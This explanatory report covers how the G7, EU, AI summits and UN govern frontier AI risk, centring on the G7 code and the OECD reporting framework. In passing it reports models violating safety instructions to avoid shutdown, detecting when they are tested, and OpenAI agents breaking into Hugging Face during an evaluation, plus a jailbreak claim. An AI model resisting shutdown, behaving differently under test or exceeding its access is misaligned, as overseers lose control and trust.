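# How the G7, the EU and Other International Forums Address Frontier AI Risk

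## What is frontier AI risk, and which international forums deal with it?

Frontier AI risk is the danger that the most capable general-purpose AI models will cause severe harm, either because someone misuses them or because they behave in ways nobody intended. A general-purpose model can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting letters. Since 2023 governments have addressed this risk in several international forums, including the G7, the European Union, a series of AI summits and the United Nations. These forums differ a good deal in what they can require.

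### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, though official definitions vary slightly. Governments adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first AI summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park. Its definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as some single-domain systems that could cause harm. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) accepted a narrower definition, which includes only general-purpose models and systems. The difference matters most in biology. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary of that year's scientific assessment, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Specialised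 tools of this kind can fall outside the Seoul definition.

The models that each definition covers also change over time. The best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Models that were at the frontier during the Bletchley summit no longer are, but they can still do any harm they could do then. A rule that covers only the frontier stops covering older models as newer ones overtake them, while a rule with a fixed threshold keeps covering them and applies to more models every year.

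### Misuse and unintended behaviour

The UK's background paper for Bletchley, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), divided the risks into misuse and loss of control. Later official texts keep roughly that division.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. The official lists centre on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) treats a risk as severe if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. A model that only repeats textbook information would presumably not meet that test.

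The public evidence is most concrete for cyberattacks. The United Nations panel reports that advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks of testing in 2026. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when it had help from such models. The models were helping defenders in these cases, but an attacker with the same model could find the same flaws.

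The other group of risks comes from unintended behaviour. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The ministers at Seoul said this might result from a model getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. So far, there is more evidence of behaviours that might lead to loss of control than of loss of control itself. The UN panel reports that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown, and that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the test results harder to trust.

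Problems have also arisen outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that policy experts discussed the breach that month as a reason for more alarm about what happens inside AI companies. An episode like this is unintended behaviour, and would become loss of control only if people could no longer stop it.

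Governments do not all name the same risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the EU code, the EU's detailed guide to its rules for general-purpose models, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), meeting in Paris in May, listed malicious cyber activity and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They left out nuclear weapons and loss of control, although they mentioned "design flaws", the closest they came to loss of control.

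### Why governments act together

Companies in two countries build almost all the leading models. According to the UN panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. More than a billion people around the world use the models each week. Governments in countries such as Kenya and Portugal have to deal with the effects of models whose training they cannot inspect and whose safeguards they did not choose, and they may not be sure of access to them. At the G7 summit in June 2026, European leaders called on the United States to share its latest models, amid concern over new American export controls, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

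Harm also crosses borders. A flaw in a common operating system exposes machines in every country where it is used. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can download it, strip out its safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer cannot recall it.

Countries can also undercut one another's rules. If one country requires strict and costly testing, a developer can train its models elsewhere or keep them out of that market, while rivals under looser rules take the customers. Other governments then have a reason to keep their own rules loose. The UN panel argues that shared standards could help avoid such a race to the bottom among companies and countries. It is less clear how strong this incentive is in practice. Frontier training needs vast quantities of chips and electricity, which are hard to move quickly, and a government with a large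 market can make its rules difficult to escape by applying them to everyone who sells there. Because so few countries host frontier developers, two or three governments could address much of the risk by regulating at home, and an agreement among all the others could not replace their regulation.

### The forums

The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or secretariat, and it works by consensus under a presidency that rotates every year. Its main text on frontier AI is the G7 code, a voluntary list of 11 actions for developers.

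The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries and permanent officials in Paris, does much of the staff work. In 2024 it tested a questionnaire on the G7 code with 20 organisations. Since February 2025 it has run the finished version, called the reporting framework, in which companies publicly describe how they apply the code. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), counted 25 published reports by May 2026.

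Unlike either of these, the EU has a legislature that passes binding law for its 27 member states, including the AI Act, and an executive, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Because the EU also takes part in the G7, the Commission's president could ask American AI executives at a lunch in June 2026 for access to their best models, while the Commission was responsible for supervising those models in Europe.

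The AI summits have no fixed membership. Each host sets the guest list and agenda, so the theme has shifted from safety at Bletchley in 2023 to "impact" in India in 2026. China joined the Bletchley declaration but does not appear on the Seoul ministers' statement six months later. The summits also led to the Network, a group of government bodies that test AI models and compare methods. Its full name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

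The United Nations has the widest membership, 193 states, and is the only forum where many of them can discuss AI governance. A UN scientific panel cites a count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on the subject. The General Assembly created that panel in 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member. The panel's 40 scientists assess evidence but make no policy recommendations, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind states or companies.

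The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it and is open to countries outside Europe.

Powerful states also talk to each other directly. The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two governments can settle questions, including military ones, that the UN's 193 member states could not, though other countries then have to accept the result. Both countries also recruit partners. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries that have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

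The forums draw on one another's work. The declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) supports putting the G7 code into practice. In 2026, the G7 ministers planned talks with the OECD and members of the Network on making risk assessments comparable.

### Events from 2023 to 2026

CAIDP gives the early G7 dates, and Tanner and colleagues cover the summer of 2026.

- May 2023: G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process, their work on advanced AI, under Japan's presidency.
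- 30 October 2023: G7 leaders issue the G7 code.
- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU adopt the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere sign safety commitments in Seoul, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records.
- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
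- 7 February 2025: The OECD opens the reporting framework.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 10 July 2025: The AI Office publishes the EU code, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
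- 29 May 2026: G7 digital ministers welcome a revised reporting framework.
- 15–17 June 2026: G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France.
- 6–7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva.
- July 2026: 29 countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Act's transparency rules take effect.

### Five points of comparison

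Comparing such different bodies requires a common standard, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides most of one. It rates international rules on three measures, which are all matters of degree and can vary independently.

Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the states or other actors that accept it. A government must keep a binding commitment even after its preferences change, and a breach gives injured states a claim to reparation. Obligation is weakest in recommendations and in texts like the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, whose signatories expressly denied any intent to be bound. Many agreements fall in between. Most arms control treaties, for example, are binding but let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

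Precision is how exactly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. A speed limit is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It ranges from plain political bargaining, through monitoring and publicity, to courts whose judgments are binding.

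Hard law scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. Precision matters less when there is a strong court, because its judgments can make a vague rule exact over time, as happened with the broad wording of European competition law. Without a third party to interpret it, a vague rule means whatever those subject to it say it means. This is a current problem for AI, where a promise to take "appropriate" precautions may leave the developer to judge what is appropriate.

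Hard law can be lenient or ineffective. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave the content of rules and compliance with them out of their definition, so that researchers can ask whether harder law changes behaviour. They also do not think harder law is always better. Where states disagree about norms or guard their sovereignty closely, they may accept only a soft text, which can shape expectations and prepare the way for a harder one.

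An AI rule can score well on all three measures and still fail to cover the companies that matter. Two more points fill this gap.

- Obligation: does the rule bind anyone in law, and if so, states or companies?
- Precision: could two honest readers disagree about whether a developer has complied?
- Delegation: who checks, apart from the developer itself?
- Membership: which states take part, and do they include those where frontier developers work?
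- Coverage: which developers does the rule reach?

The treaties that protect the ozone layer illustrate the points. Abbott and colleagues rate the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the first three, and the treaties' history provides evidence on the others.

| | Vienna Convention (1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: a binding treaty | High: a binding treaty |
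| Precision | Low: general duties, often mere exhortation | High: dated cuts in listed chemicals |
| Delegation | Low | Low at first; states later added a procedure for non-compliance |
| Membership | Now every UN member state | About two dozen signatories at first, now every UN member state |
| Coverage | Sets no limits for producers | Reaches producers of the listed chemicals through national law |

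The main change between 1985 and 1987 was in precision. Membership took longer to grow. The protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that stayed out, which also meant that producers gained less by moving to those countries. Delegation never became strong, but Abbott and colleagues judged that the later compliance procedure had some effect on behaviour.

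The same article rates much of the law of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, high on all three measures. It rates the "Group of 7" low on all three, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power. Those ratings are a quarter of a century old and describe the G7 as a body, while a single text can score differently from the forum that issued it. The Helsinki Final Act was not binding but was moderately precise. A voluntary code could likewise be precise enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had followed it.

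## How does the G7 code of conduct work?

The G7 code relies on publicity rather than government enforcement. Developers can fill in the reporting framework, and the OECD publishes their answers online for customers, rivals and researchers to read. The code's effect therefore depends largely on which developers report and how much they disclose.

### How the G7 wrote the code

G7 leaders issued the code and a set of guiding principles in October 2023, five months after they launched the Hiroshima AI Process. The principles set out 11 aims briefly, and the code gives more detailed guidance on the same points.

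Digital ministers then made both texts part of a larger package, which they endorsed on 1 December 2023 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The package also contained an OECD report on generative AI, joint projects, and principles for everyone who handles AI, including companies that only use it.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa class the code as soft law. They compared it with the G7 countries' AI rules and found that the two fit together well. This may be partly because the code is general, since a broad duty seldom conflicts with a detailed one.

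### The 11 actions

In short, the G7 asks developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks during development, before release and afterwards;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and what uses suit them;
4. share information and report incidents to other companies, governments, researchers and civil society;
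5. adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and disclose them;
6. invest in security, both physical and digital, including against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety and on risks to society;
9. give priority to AI that addresses global problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help develop international technical standards, and use them;
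11. control the data they train on, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The OECD built its questionnaire around these actions, and its wording shows how much the actions leave developers to decide. The *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2025) asks how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks" but offers no definition. Suppose one company considers a model too risky if it gives a novice any real help towards a biological weapon, and another only if a novice could build the weapon with the model alone. Both could report that they follow action 1. The OECD also asks when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all".

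Information sharing is just as loosely defined. The OECD asks whether a company shares information about incidents, "as appropriate, with relevant other stakeholders". The question sets no deadline and doesn't define an incident, and the company decides who is relevant.

The questions on public reporting are more specific, because they list what a developer might publish, including the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The developer still chooses how much of each to release.

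The OECD's most concrete questions are about security, and an outsider with access to the company could check the answers. The OECD asks how a company limits access to unreleased model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model) and whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

People could honestly disagree about whether a developer had complied with nearly any of the 11 actions. Under the action on content marking, a company should let users know that they are dealing with an AI "where possible and appropriate". The OECD asks how a company protects privacy and copyright material, and what it discloses about its training data, again "as appropriate". The actions on research, global problems and standards are closer to encouragement, since they don't specify how much money or effort to contribute and almost any contribution would count.

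### How reporting works

When it was released, the code included no way to check who followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply it and gave the task to the OECD. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024. The 20 organisations that took part came from ten countries, including Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and ranged from developers of advanced AI to auditing firms.

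An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works jointly with the OECD), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part from a base in China. Deployers, which use other companies' models, can also report, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

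The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, content marking, research and global interests. Most questions were open-ended, with no page limit for answers. The organisation answers every question, attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and submits them online.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the framework, officials then check that the organisation is from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess or verify the substance of the answers, though they may ask for supporting information that stays private. The OECD then publishes the report in full. A notice beside its list of reports states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

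Organisations have to report again every 12 months to stay listed. The OECD may also remove an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. Removal is the closest the framework comes to a sanction, but the rules don't make anyone responsible for looking for such cases. Presumably a journalist, a rival or a former employee would have to alert the OECD.

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire, version 2.0, on 28 May 2026.

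| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Format | Mostly open questions | Tick boxes combined with free text |
| Roles | The same questions for everyone | Marks questions for model developers, application developers or deployers |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Part of a general question on classifying risks | A question of their own |
| AI agents | No specific question | Several specific questions |
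| Reports published | 25 | 31 on 2 October 2026, and four more in November |

The new question on thresholds is the most relevant to frontier risk. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (2026) requires organisations to describe how they set the point at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless they reduce it. The OECD suggests basing thresholds on what a model can do or on how bad the harm would be. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general decision process instead, so it can answer the question without naming any point at which it would stop.

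Other new questions cover who has the authority to release a model, what evidence that person needs, and whether a national AI safety institute took part in the testing. Organisations can also tick which safeguards they use during testing, such as cutting the test environment off from outside networks. Readers can now count how many organisations say they do this, but they can't tell from the answers whether the barrier would hold, which is what mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

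### Who has reported, and who has not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The reporting organisations included four major developers of frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), seven Japanese companies, a Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy. Six more organisations followed that year, including Amazon in October and the Indian company Infosys in December, bringing the first-round total to 25.

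Reports from 31 organisations under version 2.0 appeared on 2 October 2026. Sixteen of the organisations had reported in the first round and 15 were new. Nine came from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian model developer, reported for the first time. Many of the other newcomers, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP, build applications or use AI in their business.

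By the end of November 2026, Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had never reported, and neither had any Chinese developer. Meta and xAI are American and Mistral is French, so all three are eligible. Amazon had not reported since 31 October 2025, which put it past the 12-month limit. According to the OECD (2026), Amazon and Mistral were among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version when it was launched. About 20 of them had used it by the end of November. Others may still follow, since the OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

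Which companies report matters more than how many do, because 31 reports from application builders would give the same total as 31 from frontier developers. For frontier risk, the useful figure is how many of the few companies that train the most capable models take part. Most of the leading American ones do, but Meta and Mistral do not. Both have released open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and customers, researchers and governments cannot use this framework to learn how either company decides what is safe to release.

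### What the OECD learned from the reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), the OECD's main study of the first round, covers 20 submissions. The OECD (2025) summarised it as evidence that developers are taking significant steps to make their systems robust and secure. Many developers reported more sophisticated ways of testing models, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to understand how a model behaves.

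The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* (2025), an earlier analysis of the first 19 reports, found that larger companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones often focused on risks in their own sector. Every participant described several layers of protection, usually technical safeguards combined with internal procedures and monitoring. Companies that sell to the public often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to give such information to clients privately. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. Watermarks and similar tools were at an early stage and were used mainly by a few large technology firms.

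These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves. They are good evidence of which practices companies consider respectable enough to claim, but weaker evidence of how often companies follow them.

The tick boxes in version 2.0 allow more exact counts. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, examines how the 31 new reports address AI agents. It found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of those, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks agents create, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life.

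Only eight of the 26 organizations described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. Such assessments matter because an agent's potential for harm depends heavily on what it can reach. The same model might be harmless in a closed chat window but dangerous with access to a company's servers. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, so the practice is not limited to large organizations.

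### What OpenAI's report reveals about its thresholds

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a 30-page example from the first round. In its answer on classifying risks, OpenAI describes two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". The company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before it releases a model that reaches "High" or continues developing one that reaches "Critical".

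OpenAI considers it dangerous to release a model rated "High", but the model can stay inside the company while staff work on safeguards. It considers a model rated "Critical" a risk even if it is never released, perhaps because someone could steal it or because it might act in ways that staff could not control. OpenAI also says that it tests for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for model autonomy, and that it has worked with the American and British safety institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for faults in GPT-4o before its release.

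OpenAI's answer on thresholds leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge them. It does not specify what a model must be able to do to count as "High", or how much risk may remain after safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced it. OpenAI also separates risks within its tolerance from those above it, but does not state what that tolerance is. It writes that relevant stakeholders, such as product teams and risk reviewers, review test results, but not who can stop a release.

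OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for the definitions, and the framework gives more detail about the thresholds. This makes the G7 report mainly an index to OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI writes the framework and can change it, which could alter what the report means without anyone editing the report.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long, and nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. The answer to the question on unreasonable risks is a single sentence referring the reader there. Anthropic answers a few questions directly, reporting for instance that it trains all new staff on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety thresholds, and that it has signed an agreement with other frontier developers to share information about threats.

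By comparison, Bogen and colleagues list Google's report at 28 pages and Microsoft's at 60. Length is a poor measure of candour, and Anthropic's website may well contain more than a rival's long answer. But a reader comparing the four companies on one question has to gather material from several places, some of which may have changed since April 2025.

### Why the reports are hard to compare and verify

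Bogen and colleagues examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. They found that the companies had reported on different things. Thirteen reports described practices across a whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some companies wrote as developers and others as deployers. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside documents.

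Verification was harder still because most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the work had any effect. This was partly because many of the questions were about whether an organisation did something, and companies simply confirmed that they did.

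Bogen and colleagues also suggest why the largest developers can be among the least specific. Companies under close public scrutiny already publish policies and technical documents that they control, and they can point to these instead of writing a new answer. Smaller organisations with less on their websites often explained their practices in the report itself.

Version 2.0 addresses part of this criticism. It distinguishes between developers and deployers and gives everyone the same boxes to tick, as Bogen and colleagues had recommended in broad terms. They also wanted companies to show which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found. The new version includes questions about outside testing, but the OECD still does not verify the answers. Readers can now compare companies' claims more easily, but they have little more evidence for judging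 whether those claims are true.

A stricter system might lead some companies to stop reporting. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participating organisations, met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports. A company with weak practices has a reason to avoid a ranking, and it can stop reporting because the system is voluntary. But a company with strong practices gains little reputation if readers cannot tell its report from a weaker one. The G7 would need some other reward or pressure to keep both kinds of company reporting. One idea in the study is for governments and large customers to take good reports into account when they choose suppliers.

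### The case for peer learning and wide membership

Supporters of the framework see its purpose differently. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, presents it as a way for organisations to build their own capacity and coordination, as well as a source of transparency. To answer the questions, a company's engineers, lawyers and security staff have to agree on who is responsible for what, and they may find that some tasks have no one responsible for them. Participants told the OECD that the process had helped them clarify roles and compare themselves with others, benefits that don't require an outsider to verify the answers.

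Reporting plausibly improves internal coordination, particularly at smaller companies that have never written their procedures down. But the evidence comes mainly from organisations that chose to take part, which are likely to be the ones that found it worthwhile. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report in the first round, according to Bogen and colleagues. Better internal coordination alone also doesn't show whether reporting changes what frontier developers do.

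Learning from other companies' reports also depends on detail. A security team gains little from reading that a rival has a security policy, but a finding such as the one on agents shows the other 18 organisations a practice that eight of their peers have adopted and they have not described. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that participants in a discussion at the India summit argued that voluntary frameworks can complement national policy by speeding up such learning. A questionnaire is quicker to change than a statute, and the OECD added its questions on agents about 15 months after the original launch.

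Reporting could also become cheaper for companies that have to comply with EU law, because they could reuse much of their evidence. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on matters that the EU rules cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions. Companies' answers would also be public in a common format.

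The Japanese case also rests on membership. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the aims of the Hiroshima AI Process. It began with 49 countries and regions. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU, according to the Japanese news report *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (Akinai, 2026). A Partners' Community of companies and international bodies supports the group's work. It grew from 27 members at the time of the Brookings study to 52 in October 2026. According to CAIDP, the Friends Group announced an Action Plan 2026 in Tokyo in March 2026. G7 ministers welcomed the plan in May.

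This extends the code's reach beyond the G7. A government in the Friends Group can encourage its companies to report and can refer to the code when writing its own rules, without negotiating a treaty. But joining commits it to little, and most of the 69 countries have no frontier developer to influence. Adding supporters also does not by itself produce more reports. Akinai points out that seven Japanese companies reported in April 2025 and seven in October 2026, even though Japan started the process and promotes it more than any other country.

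Akinai sees a different advantage for Japan in the Hiroshima process, which already exists and gives Japan a central place. If countries created a new international body, they would have to decide again how to design it and who should lead it. When the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier models in October 2026, their chair listed the reporting framework among the existing work they could use.

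## What has the G7 done about frontier models since 2025?

Since 2025 the G7 has shifted its focus from spreading AI through the economy to securing frontier models, but it has not adopted new rules for the companies that build them. Three texts from 2026 record most of what it did.

| | Ministers' declaration, 29 May | Leaders' growth statement, 17 June | Chair's statement, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
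| Who issued it | All the digital ministers | All the leaders | France, as chair |
| Risks named | Design flaws, weak cybersecurity, misuse | "Potential risks", including to finance | Weak cybersecurity, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, misuse |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Praised | Not mentioned | Among the existing work to build on |
| Next step | Talks on comparing risk assessments | Work for finance ministers and cyber experts | Possibly a high-level group |

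### From adoption to security

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and hosted the leaders at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), an analysis for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, reports that 47% of the commitments in that summit's declarations were on digital matters. The leaders' main text on the subject was "AI for Prosperity", and the follow-up was mostly about growth. Ministers meeting in Montréal that December issued the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which sets out steps to help small and medium-sized firms start using AI. Their general declaration (2025) from the same day was also about prosperity and competitiveness.

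In October 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, issued a statement on AI. According to the British finance ministry, the statement encourages governments to monitor developments and deal with new cybersecurity risks early (HM Treasury, 2025).

France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026. By February it had made AI security one of its four digital priorities, alongside AI for small companies, sustainable technology and the protection of children online (Newman and Coin-Deleau, 2026, *France says digital G7 priorities include security, AI uptake, children's safety*). Kirton (2026) writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that the later release of Anthropic's Mythos model shocked all the G7 leaders because it exposed weaknesses in the systems that protect their armed forces, governments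 and infrastructure.

The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May reflects both priorities. The ministers put secure AI first and adoption second, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. They used the term "advanced AI" and never "frontier". They also endorsed a document that offers a common vocabulary for describing how open a model is. This could help governments discuss open-weight models, since companies use "open" to mean several different things. But the ministers mainly described openness as good for innovation, and did not address what a developer should do before publishing a model that could help an attacker.

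### What the United States ordered in June

On 12 June, three days before the leaders met at Évian, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used an export control directive to order the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

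Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. Presumably it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check nationality.

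The order was a letter to one company about two models. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some accounts make the order sound broader. Kirton, for example, describes an executive order, signed by President Trump, that denied foreigners America's best AI models in general. Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the letter, but it set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

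The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the version Anthropic reviewed, a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, without any jailbreak. It also said that outside testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None of them, it said, had found a way to unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

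Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. The company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The order treated allies and adversaries alike, so companies and public agencies in the other G7 countries had lost access to the models overnight. Those countries had no part in the decision, and its effect mattered more to them than its cause. On the way to the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for wider access to Mythos. In the French view, according to Al Majalla's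 *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the people who defend power grids and other essential services need such models too.

### What the leaders agreed at Évian

The summit's session on AI was a working lunch on 17 June, with the theme of "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, as did those of smaller developers, including Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to AI executives unprecedented. Kirton notes one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and companies, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

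The guest list included a company from every G7 country, even though the three large American developers were far ahead of the rest. Bitter reads this as a sign that the other governments did not intend to depend on American models indefinitely. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders. That may overstate their role, since they were there to talk and the leaders' growth statement gave them no duties.

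The leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, but none was devoted to frontier AI. They dealt with it in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which handed out three pieces of work:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including for the financial system, productivity and jobs. Supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies are to take part.
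- The Cyber Expert Group is to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies are encouraged to talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

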